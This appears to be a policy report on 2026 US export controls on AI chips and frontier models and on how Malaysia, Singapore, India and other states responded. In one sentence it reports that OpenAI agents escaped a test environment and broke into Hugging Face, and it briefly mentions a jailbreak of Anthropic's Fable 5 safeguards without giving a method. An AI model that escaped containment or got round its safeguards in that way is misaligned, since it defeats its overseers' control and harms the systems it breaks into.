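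One of the six is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Apex lent money to Megaspeed in 2024 through Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary that pledged its entire business as collateral. Speedmatrix had assets of about $2.14 billion at the end of that year. The loan gave a Chinese company a financial claim on a large buyer of American chips, but it does not show that any chips went to China. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that the listing is a mistake.

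The case became a political scandal in November 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports of an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. US authorities suspect her of spying for China, which calls the accusation groundless. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang on the day the US blacklisted Megaspeed. Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal* rightly separates the reported affair from the investigation of Megaspeed's chip dealings, which began well before the relationship became public.

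US officials cited a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion. A company can meet that standard without having diverted anything, so the blacklisting does not prove the allegation. The officials did not specify the products involved or their intended recipients, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*.

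### Why an inspection did not end the suspicion

American officials had already visited Megaspeed for an end-use check in June 2025. Head Topics' *US adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist over Nvidia AI chip diversion probe* reports that US and Singapore law enforcement made an on-site visit that year and interviewed Alice Huang. Press accounts omit the number of chips the officers counted, the buildings they entered and their conclusions, so it is unclear whether they cleared the company on any point.

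Even a complete check of a data centre's chips against sales records would have been good evidence against smuggling only up to the day of the visit. It would not have shown who was using the chips from abroad, who had paid for them or where they would be a month later. To learn about remote access, investigators would have needed customer contracts, ownership records and computer usage logs. Megaspeed's purchases were also spread across several companies and at least two countries, so a visit to one site might have missed chips held at another.

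In 2025, renting American chips to Chinese companies appeared to be legal in many cases. A data centre that did this could have passed an inspection for missing chips while supplying the computing power that the United States later decided to restrict.

For Singapore, the case is a discouraging example of cooperation. Its officers took part in a visit to the company, but about 17 months later the United States named the whole country as a diversion risk. American officials could reply that they can learn little from one visit about Singapore's other buyers. The Tech Portal also mentions reports that the United States put hidden trackers in some chip shipments. If so, it was not relying only on buyers' declarations and visits.

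### A changing account of what was legal

The rule also gives companies reason to doubt that American assurances will last. WilmerHale quotes the bureau's earlier advice that its regulations did not cover supplying computing power as a service, because the supplier did not ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the customer. The bureau had also supported a bill in Congress to give it authority over remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had this authority.

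In May 2026 the bureau clarified a 2023 control on sales. CM Trade Law (2026) explains that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences for advanced chips, whatever country they were in. The guidance did not require genuine data-centre operators who were otherwise following the rules to stop using their chips "until further notice" (BIS, 2026).

In November the bureau went further and claimed, in a passage quoted by Holland & Knight, that the 2023 control had always covered exports made on behalf of a Chinese company, including those where the company was the only remote user of a data centre or used more than half of its computing power. The bureau advised anyone who had broken the rule to report themselves. It can point out that the 2023 text did cover chips "for an entity" based in China. But a Malaysian company that had built a data centre mainly for one Chinese customer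 might now learn that, in the US government's view, its supplier had needed a licence all along.

US policy towards China made the rule look less consistent. The United States had allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under licence. Head Topics cites a Reuters report from June that Washington had held off blacklisting DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies flagged as security risks, to avoid tension with Beijing. An official in Kuala Lumpur could conclude that the United States found it easier to confront Southeast Asian companies than Chinese ones. But Southeast Asian data centres could still get the newest chips, which were more valuable than the H200, so the United States had a security reason to close that route even while allowing some older chips to be sold directly to China.

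Analysts told The Straits Times that the rule is also inconsistent because Chinese companies can still lease data centres inside the United States, although large American cloud companies are unlikely to risk taking them as customers. The analysts thought the rule had been rushed through, because the document contained several drafting errors.

### Singapore

Within hours of the announcement, two Singapore ministries said they were studying the measure and talking to affected companies about its possible effects. They neither endorsed nor criticised the rule.

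Singapore's broader position is that it does not enforce other countries' export controls, but it has offered to facilitate American checks and wants "trusted access" to the technology. This protects its sovereignty, because the government can help American officials arrange to inspect a data centre in Singapore without accepting that American law applies there. It can also prosecute companies for breaking Singaporean law, for example by lying about where goods are going.

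After the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore would continue its own investigation. The Straits Times also reports that Singapore has banned Alice Huang from returning. These steps give the United States some of what it wants, but Singapore is acting under its own authority and can decide what to do with what its investigation finds.

Under "trusted access", Singapore could argue that if it helps to check buyers, those who pass should get chips quickly. The argument resembles the nuclear bargain, but Singapore has no treaty to cite, so it depends on the United States valuing its help enough to keep its side of the bargain.

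### Malaysia

Malaysia said it would comply, and it had already started to tighten its own rules. The week before the US announcement, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. Reports of a coming American rule were already circulating, so Malaysia may have been trying to influence the rule or prepare for it.

The two disclosures would be more useful together than separately. If a data centre had imported 10,000 GPUs but used only enough electricity to run 2,000, its operator would have to explain where the others were. They might be in storage, or someone might have moved them. But power use would not show who the customers were, so Malaysia would need other records to find out how much computing power Chinese companies were renting.

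The disclosure requirement would also partly fill a gap in Malaysia's July 2025 permit rule, which does not cover chips that stay in the country, because the government could learn how many there are. This serves Malaysia's interests as well as American ones. Under the new US rule, exporters send Washington monthly reports on chips bound for American-owned data centres in Malaysia. Without its own reporting requirement, the Malaysian government could know less about those chips than the US government does.

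Malaysia's promise to comply went further than Singapore's offer to facilitate checks, perhaps because Malaysia had more to lose. Three of the seven blacklisted companies are based there, and its data-centre industry has grown faster than any other in the region. The promise does not mean that Malaysia accepts the American account of the risk, since a government can tell its companies to obey a foreign rule so that they keep their suppliers.

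### Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil

Indonesia said it would review the rule and offered a technical dialogue, a milder form of cooperation than Malaysia's. The dialogue could cover which chips need licences, what records a data centre should keep and how Indonesian officials could show that their controls work. It would let Indonesia ask for better terms without first promising to enforce the rule.

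Thailand's position is less clear, even though the United States has blacklisted a Thai company linked to Megaspeed and analysts expect Thailand to lose investment. Its government may have responded privately or in statements that the English-language press did not report, so its apparent silence does not mean that it agrees with the rule.

Brazil, the only one of the five countries outside Southeast Asia, has not commented on the rule, though its silence would be more surprising if it lasted. On 24 November, eight days after the rule's release, Brazil voted for Russia's draft resolution on wider access to AI. But the draft was on the committee's agenda for other reasons, and Brazil might well have voted the same way without the rule.

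### The expected costs

Most analysts The Straits Times consulted expected Malaysia to lose the most, because it had gained the most from the region's data-centre boom. Lim Siew Khee of the brokerage CGS International expected slower spending on AI into 2027, particularly in Malaysia and Thailand, as investors waited to learn how licensing would work. She thought ordinary business computing, government AI projects and the move of domestic services online would sustain other data-centre investment.

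Singapore could also lose business, since it has an estimated 1.6 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in more than 70 facilities. Some data centres were worth building partly because Chinese customers would rent them. A developer who can no longer count on those customers might build a smaller centre or none, even if the United States would have licensed the chips.

None of these forecasts put a figure on the loss, and the analysts made them within days of the announcement. A country's total investment could also hide a change in ownership. If American companies expand in Malaysia because they need no country licence, local companies could lose business while the country's total capacity keeps growing.

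Leah Fahy of the consultancy Capital Economics expected the United States to tighten its controls again. Congress was considering whether to require chip tracking and further restrict China's remote access in its annual defence bill, which was due to pass in December. If she is right, a government deciding how much to concede has to consider that complying with the November rule might not protect its companies from the next one.

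### Acceptance, dependence or bargaining?

A government that accepted the rule's purpose would want to stop diversion even when the United States was not watching, and there is some evidence that Malaysia did. It introduced its permit rule two months after the United States had abandoned the 2025 Diffusion Rule, and it announced the disclosure requirement before the new rule came out. But the United States was pressing Malaysia about smuggling both times.

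Dependence on Nvidia better explains how quickly the countries responded. Nvidia supplies the chips that the region's data centres were built to use, and Chinese companies could not quickly replace them in large numbers. Under the rule, Asianet Newsable reports, the Commerce Department will also monitor countries that tolerate evasion and may consider restricting imports from them. A country that sells electronics to the United States could therefore lose export sales as well as its supply of AI chips.

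The rule also rewards cooperation. US officials consider a country's export controls and its help with enforcement when they decide on licences, so each new Malaysian reporting requirement strengthens the case for approving a Malaysian application. Singapore's request for trusted access and Indonesia's offer of technical talks make sense as opening positions in a negotiation over licences. Case-by-case licensing leaves plenty of room for bargaining with countries other than China. A senior White House official reportedly said that export controls would not be up for negotiation at that week's Asia-Pacific summit, but that remark concerned China.

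Singapore and Malaysia were most likely bargaining from a position of dependence. They cooperated on enforcement, where the United States needed their help, and Singapore avoided conceding that American law applied on its territory. Indonesia may have been bargaining in the same way, but its offer to talk is too little evidence to be confident.

Later decisions could test this explanation. If the United States removes Malaysia from the list and Malaysia then drops its disclosure requirement, the requirement was probably a concession. If Malaysia keeps it, the government may have wanted the information for its own use. Governments may also be franker in the comments they send by 19 January 2027 than in their first statements, since a detailed complaint about the exemption for American companies would be more useful there than in a press release.

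Licensing decisions will matter more than either. If cooperative countries get chips promptly, their governments can tell critics at home that accepting American checks was worthwhile. If Malaysian companies still wait months while their American-owned competitors import the same chips without a licence, it will be much harder to argue that further cooperation is anything but submission.

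## Are limits on access to frontier models received like limits on chips?

A company that cannot import advanced chips can often still use an American model over the internet, unless someone restricts the model too. A government can require a licence before a developer exports a model's weights or gives foreigners access to it. The developer can also choose to limit the model to selected users. Finally, a government can ban the use of foreign models at home, as some US policymakers want to do with Chinese ones. India is the best-documented case of a developing state facing export licensing and developers' own limits. It reacted to them with more urgency than it had to the chip caps of January 2025, but it also found substitutes faster.

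### The weights control of 2025

The 2025 Diffusion Rule required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, anywhere in the world. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), the control covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The 50,000 H100 chips that a middle-tier country could license would have needed about two months to perform that many operations at 40 per cent of their top speed.

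Middle-tier countries could buy chips up to a cap but had no such allowance for model weights. Officials would by default refuse a licence to any company based outside the United States and its favoured allies. Even in an allied country, a company had to store the weights in a facility that met American security standards. The United States had reason to be stricter about weights than about chips, because nobody can take back a stolen copy.

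The control also applied to models that foreign companies trained on controlled American chips. An Indian company that trained such a model in India could have needed American permission to send its weights to a customer in Bangladesh.

The rule exempted open models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since there was little point in restricting a model when a stronger one was freely available. So if a company in China or elsewhere had released a more powerful open model, the United States would have stopped requiring licences for every American model weaker than it.

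The United States withdrew its export control on closed model weights in May 2025, along with the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule, and did not revive it in November 2026. Malaysian and Indian officials barely mentioned weights in their recorded reactions. The control would have had little effect on their citizens at first, because they could still use American models online and developers rarely give customers closed weights.

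### Mythos and its first users

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Outlook Business' *Why India Is Seeking Access to Anthropic's Mythos Despite Security Concerns* reports Anthropic's claim that Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave about 40 organisations early access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. They included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, but no Indian company, according to Mint's *India in talks with US for 'equitable' access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*. Later that year, OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra in stages because of cyber risks.

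Security is a good reason to start with a small group. A model that helps a bank find a flaw can also help a thief exploit it, and each new user is another possible source of leaks. The choice of partners also helped outsiders, because when the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, an Indian bank can get the fix by installing the update. But the partners had no reason to examine software the bank wrote for itself. If attackers obtained a comparable model before the bank did, the bank would have to defend that software with weaker tools.

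*India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access* (Kumar, 2026) reported that India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, called the new danger "as big as a threat of war". She told banks to strengthen their defences, and the government opened talks with Washington and Anthropic. It wanted "equitable" access, and officials worried about favouring some Indian companies over others. Nasscom, the Indian software industry's association, asked to join Glasswing. In their reported remarks, officials asked for access but did not accuse the United States of protecting its lead.

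In June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The Indian Express reported on 7 June that several Indian agencies, including the government's computer emergency team, CERT-In, were understood to have received access (*Project Glasswing*, 2026).

### The order of 12 June

Five days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Fable 5, released that week, used the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5 but had safeguards against risky uses. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), a US company had warned officials that researchers could get around those safeguards.

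The US government's order limiting foreign access to two Anthropic models covered foreigners inside the United States, including some of the company's own employees. Anthropic said it could not separate foreigners from American users at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. The shutdown lasted almost three weeks. Anthropic also objected that a "narrow potential jailbreak", a way around one safeguard, did not justify recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users (LBC, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*).

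The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the 2026 order as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Mondaq adds that the department had never before treated access to a model as an export. The Diffusion Rule had not restricted online use, so the 2026 order was much more disruptive for customers abroad, who lost a service they were already using.

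The order did not single out developing states. A British engineer lost access along with an Indian one, whereas the 2025 chip rules had put their countries in different tiers. But the first exemption favoured Americans. On 26 June the department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, and Anthropic described the approved users as US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure.

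Another developer, which Mondaq does not name, said the same day that it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. It had told the government who the partners were. When officials can influence which partners a company chooses, a foreign government may have to persuade both Washington and the developer to give it access.

### How India responded

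By 15 June the Indian government had asked NITI Aayog, its policy think tank, to find the gaps in the country's AI strategy. Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* cites an Economic Times report that the aim was domestically controlled infrastructure that would reduce the effect of any future loss of access. The government's AI programme already had more than 38,000 GPUs, about twice the number announced in January 2025.

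India also kept negotiating. On 13 July its information technology secretary, S. Krishnan, said that access to Mythos was still under discussion and that US export restrictions remained a hurdle, according to the news agency IANS in *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). Meanwhile, CERT-In had set up a "war room" to find and fix flaws using other models, which Krishnan estimated had 60 to 70 per cent of Mythos's capabilities.

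Krishnan's account conflicts with the June report that CERT-In already had access. The Commerce Department's order may have cut the agency off in between, or Anthropic may have selected the agencies before they could use the model, since each new organisation first had to meet the company's security requirements.

It is also hard to know what 60 to 70 per cent means for a bank's security. If the substitutes find most common flaws but miss the hardest ones, the bank will have fixed many problems but still be exposed to an attacker with Mythos.

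As with the Cray, India negotiated while working on an alternative, but this time it did not have to wait years for one. It also had some commercial leverage, because Anthropic wanted Indian business. Aishwarya Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*, writes that India accounted for 5.8 per cent of Anthropic's customers in 2025. She adds that the company had opened an office in Bengaluru and made three senior appointments for the country in seven months.

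India's experience is a poor guide to what Brazil or the governments of Africa and South-East Asia thought of the Mythos release. A small state may run equally vulnerable banking software but have no large market to offer Anthropic and too few specialists to staff a war room.

### Open models as a substitute

A government that has downloaded an open model can run it on its own computers, and no later decision in Washington or Beijing can switch it off. The shutdown in June showed how quickly customers could move. Aishwarya Lakshmi T reports that Lindy, an AI start-up, moved all its work on Anthropic's models to the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that Chinese open models took the top four places on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models.

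Open models can also be more useful for defence than restricted American ones. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face's co-founder, Clément Delangue, later said the company had used a Chinese model to help defend itself because comparable American tools had more restrictions, according to the Indian Express article *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

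Attackers can also download an open model, and its developer cannot recall it if someone finds a dangerous use. A state that welcomes open models as protection against American refusals of access therefore accepts a risk that Anthropic was trying to limit by choosing its users.

In early 2025 an article in the American newsletter From the New World argued that controlling both weights and chips would push developing countries towards Chinese AI. It praised the exemption for open models, which poor countries could adapt cheaply. The events of June partly support this, since some customers did switch. But Lindy is a private company that was reacting to an outage, and Chinese models were also cheaper, so its decision is weak evidence of what governments would do.

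Open models reduce a state's dependence on American developers, but the state still needs chips to run them. Chinese developers also need chips to train them, and some of those chips are American. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to Business Standard, which cites Nikkei Asia. If so, the November 2026 chip rule could slow the development of the open models that other countries use as substitutes. DeepSeek plans to train its next model mainly on Huawei chips, with a target date of 2027, which would make the company less vulnerable to the rule.

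### The debate on banning Chinese models

US policymakers have discussed restricting Chinese models on national security grounds since July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3, an open model that came closer to the best American ones at a much lower price. One fear, which From the New World also raised, is that Chinese suppliers could build hidden weaknesses into their systems.

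Nvidia has signed open letters against such restrictions. It has a commercial interest, because American businesses that run Chinese models still need chips. Small and medium-sized firms like these models because they are cheap. Enforcement would be difficult, since the model files are already on computers around the world. A source at a Chinese AI laboratory told Nikkei Asia that Congress could make it illegal to download and deploy the models, which might discourage businesses even if it did not remove the files.

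Such a ban would apply to people and companies in the United States, so a hospital in Nairobi could keep using Kimi K3. Developing states would have a stronger grievance if the United States asked them to adopt the same ban or made it a condition of chip licences, because it would then be restricting access to its own models while discouraging use of the alternative. The restrictions reported so far include neither measure.

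### The Security Council exchange

On 23 September 2026, France convened a UN Security Council meeting on the risks of frontier AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for common testing standards, stronger verification and international reporting of serious incidents (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). Incident reporting is a transparency measure of the kind that companies and universities proposed in 2023.

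The US representative, Michael Kratsios, said his country "totally rejects" any global scheme to control superintelligence. *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (News, 2026) reports that he urged other governments to write their own laws and build "sovereign infrastructure and domestic capacity". This advice may appeal to states that dislike outside control, but a country that needs an American licence to buy chips depends partly on US approval to build that infrastructure.

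China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly in a "quest for digital hegemony". He also objected to forcing countries to choose other technology over China's, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. His call for open-source AI suited both developing states that want models they can keep and China, whose companies publish many of those models and want foreign users.

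Two developing countries on the Council also complained. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, said that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" or receive standards they had little part in writing, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He said a safety agenda could become a strategy of technological exclusion if a few countries set the pace while restrictions held others back.

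Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports that in the same speech Dar asked for confidence-building measures on military and foundational AI systems, so he did not reject transparency. He objected to leaving the decisions to "a handful of companies or capitals".

In November another Pakistani diplomat, Syed Haider Shah, made the peaceful-uses argument at the Council. According to the Turkish-language report *Pakistan BM Daimi Temsilcisi Shah, nükleer komutada yapay zeka kullanımına karşı çıktı*, he said that states must not use technological security as a reason to block others' access to technology and infrastructure, and that all states, especially developing ones, keep their right to use technology peacefully. This wording could apply equally to chips in a data centre and to a model.

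### Models, chips or both?

Governments at the UN seldom distinguish limits on model access from limits on chips. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from the General Assembly's annual debate in September. Bangladesh wanted technology transfer and affordable access, and Barbados wanted every state to help shape the rules. South Africa and the Democratic Republic of the Congo linked AI to the minerals they supply. Nigeria's vice-president said his country refused to "surrender our technological future to paranoia". In the passages quoted, none of these governments named Mythos or a chip rule. They objected more broadly to a few countries controlling AI, as did the sponsors of Russia's draft resolution that November.

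Limits on chips and limits on models can affect different needs. Malaysia worried about chip limits because it could lose data centres and investment. India wanted Mythos because its banks and power grids might face attacks from people with similar tools. Access to a model can also end more suddenly than access to chips. The June order took away a service within hours, while a data centre can keep using most of its installed chips when the rules for new ones change.

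Limits on chips are still likely to cause the more lasting grievance. CERT-In could start work with other models while it waited for Mythos, but Malaysian data centres cannot easily replace Nvidia's chips in large numbers. India's plan to depend less on American models also requires GPUs, whose sale the United States can restrict. This could change if developers withhold a model with an important defensive use that open models cannot match for years. States without access would then have a security grievance that more chips alone could not quickly resolve.

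## How do rival US and Chinese offers shape the response?

Malaysia's data centres cannot easily replace Nvidia's chips, but the government can still bargain if China also wants its business. In September 2026, Malaysia was reportedly leaning towards Huawei chips for a government computing project. Two months later, the United States offered $50 million towards the project. That sum was small compared with Malaysia's data-centre industry, which China cannot currently supply.

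### What a buyer stands to lose

Besides refusing licences and restricting imports, the United States may impose new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion of the November 2026 chip rule, lower their status in its export control system and blacklist the companies involved, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

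Suppliers can restrict sales more than the law requires. Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia* cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia had stopped manufacturers such as Dell from shipping servers to clients in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The rule does not ban such shipments. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*, distributors also reportedly refused to sell chips to any company that rents computing power to Chinese businesses, even in amounts below the rule's threshold. Malaysia can negotiate with Washington over licences, but it has little influence over a company that can sell the same chips to American customers who are short of them.

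Malaysia depends on both powers. The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports that data-centre and cloud projects made up 35.2 per cent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. The United States was the largest foreign investor, at about 60 billion ringgit, and China invested about 38 billion. But *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, also in The Straits Times, cites industry estimates that about half of Malaysia's data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Malaysia could therefore lose many of its customers if it obeys the American rule, and it risks losing its chips if it doesn't.

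The Malaysian bank CIMB estimated that the rule could reduce Malaysia's economic growth by 0.19 percentage points in 2027 in the worst case, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. That case assumed six months of disruption to data centres and the postponement of a quarter of ongoing construction. Malaysia could absorb that loss because its economy was growing by more than 5 per cent a year. Defying the United States could cost much more if it restricted imports, because semiconductors make up about 40 per cent of Malaysia's exports.

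### Can China supply the chips?

In July 2025, only the United States could export advanced AI chips in large quantities, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study *The Other AI Race* (Lu and Winter-Levy, 2025). US controls on chipmaking tools limited China's output, and China could not make enough chips for its own companies.

By September 2026, Huawei was at least bidding for foreign government contracts. The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning* cites unnamed sources who said Malaysia was considering the Ascend 910C because Huawei was still making only limited numbers of its more advanced Ascend 950 chips. A purchase would be the first known case of a foreign government officially choosing Chinese AI chips over American ones. It was unclear how many chips Malaysia would buy, but the project's whole budget was 2 billion ringgit,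 less than 2 per cent of the data-centre and cloud investment Malaysia approved in nine months. Huawei could therefore supply the project without being able to supply the wider industry.

China's own chip shortage makes large exports unlikely for now. China rents roughly a quarter of its AI computing power abroad, and the Institute for Progress estimates that another 22 per cent comes from smuggled Nvidia chips. If these estimates are roughly right and the United States enforces its rule, Chinese companies will need many more chips from Huawei, leaving fewer for foreign buyers. The Korea JoongAng Daily article cites a report that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, has already abandoned a $150 million lease of data-centre capacity in Indonesia.

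Lu and Winter-Levy point out that DeepSeek's models can run on Huawei's Ascend chips, which are good enough for many routine tasks. A ministry that wants a chatbot for its public services therefore has more choice of suppliers than a company that wants to train a frontier model. But a buyer who chooses Huawei is still exposed to American rules, since the Trump administration warned in 2025 that using the Ascend 910C anywhere could violate US export controls.

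### The contest for Malaysia's government cloud

Malaysia wanted its own government cloud to keep sensitive information under its control. 최 reports in *말레이시아, 美 경고에도 화웨이 AI 칩 채택 검토* that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim was uneasy about the US Cloud Act, which can require American companies to hand over data they store abroad. Malaysia had reportedly chosen Telekom Malaysia, which already worked closely with Huawei, to run the project. US officials worried that Malaysia would use Huawei equipment to process intelligence they had shared with it. Malaysian security officials planned talks in Washington, and the government was considering another tender that would give American companies a larger role.

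On 18 November 2026, two days after the United States announced the chip rule, the US and Malaysian governments said they would cooperate on Malaysia's sovereign AI cloud. The United States offered $50 million, about a tenth of the project's cost. *'Whoever wins SI wins'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House said a US consortium would build the cloud. Malaysia's communications regulator was more cautious, saying that Malaysia would decide the design and procurement, and that American companies could take part only under Malaysian law and after reaching the necessary agreements (The Business Times, *US, Malaysia to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development*).

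Malaysia accepted American help without publicly ruling out Huawei. The timing suggests its interest in Huawei improved the American offer, though the United States had been promoting its AI exports in the region since at least May. Huawei's bid to build a data centre for Egypt's government also prompted the Trump administration to prepare a counterbid. A state with no project large enough to attract Huawei would find it harder to get the same attention.

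### What each side has announced and delivered

The table compares the main offers as they stood in late November 2026.

| Offer | What was announced | What had been delivered |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Exports Program | Packages of chips, models and software with US government support | A list of 33 approved groups of sellers |
| Pax Silica | Secure supply chains and joint investment | A membership that includes several developing states |
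| Gulf chip agreements | Very large data centres and chip sales | Export approvals with security conditions |
| US–ASEAN AI SPARK | Support for AI projects in Southeast Asia | An offer of help with Malaysia's cloud |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | A new intergovernmental body in Shanghai | A founding agreement signed by 29 countries |
| Chinese training | 5,000 places for developing countries and 100 scholarships for ASEAN students | The scholarships are for 2027 |
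| China–ASEAN Year of AI Cooperation | Joint work on AI applications and training in 2027 | Not yet begun |

### American packages, with conditions

The American AI Exports Program helps groups of companies sell complete AI systems abroad, from chips to finished applications. The US government now calls AI "Super Intelligence" (SI) and has renamed the programme accordingly. The government named the first 33 groups on 16 November 2026, the day it announced the chip rule. US diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu" (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). Approved groups get faster export control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. A Malaysian buyer may therefore find it quicker to order a whole American system than to import chips for a system of its own.

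The programme also gives governments a reason to talk to Huawei. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* explains that a proposal has a stronger case if it targets a market where American involvement could sway the choice between American and Chinese technology. A government that has already settled on American suppliers might therefore receive less help than an undecided one.

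Several of the deals President Trump announced in Southeast Asia that week were not yet contracts. The Philippines and the United States agreed to partner on a government cloud, and Brunei's network company intended to award a data-centre tender to the American company Vertiv. *Trump unveils $17 billion of Southeast Asia deals for US firms*, in The Straits Times, reports that the White House valued all the trip's deals at more than $17 billion, but $12 billion of that was an aircraft order. AI SPARK, which the United States and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) launched in July 2026, is supposed to help with the work on Malaysia's cloud.

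Pax Silica is a US-led group that aims to secure the supply chains for chips and AI. Singapore and the Philippines belong to it, and India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in early 2026. VietnamPlus' *US, ASEAN hold first ministerial meeting on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that a US official promoted it to ASEAN ministers in May as a network of trusted partners that would also invest jointly in Southeast Asia. Yet Singapore is on the list of countries with a higher than normal risk of diversion despite its membership. The listing is consistent with membership, since a friendly government may still have smugglers in its ports, but other governments may wonder what trusted status is worth if it does not make chips easier to buy.

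### The Gulf agreements

The Gulf states obtained far more chips than the 2025 Diffusion Rule would have allowed under ordinary licences. In May 2025, the week the United States withdrew that rule, President Trump visited the region and announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the White House, the United Arab Emirates promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and to protect US technology from diversion.

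Approvals took longer. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, or the equivalent, subject to strict security and reporting requirements. Either order would have exceeded even the Diffusion Rule's doubled cap for countries that reached an agreement with Washington.

A year later, Qatar reached a similar understanding. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes an agreement to allow exports of advanced chips worth tens of billions of dollars. The agreement permits sales, so it does not show how many chips Qatar has received.

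The Gulf governments accepted American conditions in return for a large and specific benefit, which suggests that intrusive checks need not prevent a deal. But they also had money, energy and plans to invest in the United States, whereas Kenya could accept the same checks and still be unable to pay for the chips. Lu and Winter-Levy criticised Washington in 2025 for concentrating on "a handful of wealthy dictatorships" while mostly overlooking countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya.

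They proposed offering these countries data centres and public-service applications in return for cooperation on export controls, better data-centre security and the removal of Chinese networking equipment from sensitive systems. They did not think the United States should demand exclusivity. They warned that if it refused to tolerate any Chinese technology, it might have to settle for smaller partners such as Costa Rica and Uruguay.

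### Chinese institutions, training and infrastructure

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. They included Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) also names Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela and reports ten African founders. Seven of ASEAN's 11 members have joined, including Malaysia.

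The agreement commits WAICO to cooperation, global governance and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". The reported terms do not promise members chips, but WAICO offers governments a place in an organisation from the start, which many of them want. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the conference in Shanghai that "every nation needs a seat at the table", as KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports. But China proposed the organisation and hosts it, so it is not yet clear how much influence members will have.

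President Xi Jinping also announced 5,000 places in AI training and seminars for developing countries, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). China and ASEAN have designated 2027 as a year of AI cooperation, and Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reports that a China–ASEAN academy will offer 100 full scholarships that year. Training can help a ministry with few specialists, but it does not provide the computing power those specialists need.

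China's record in digital infrastructure is much stronger. The Atlantic Council's *Navigating the US-PRC tech competition in the Global South* counts more than 750 Chinese projects in 122 countries between 2000 and 2021, including telecommunications networks, data centres and undersea cables. The projects involved more than $70 billion in financing, investment and grants. Huawei and other Chinese companies reportedly charge 30 to 40 per cent less than their American and European competitors, and Chinese state lenders help pay for the work.

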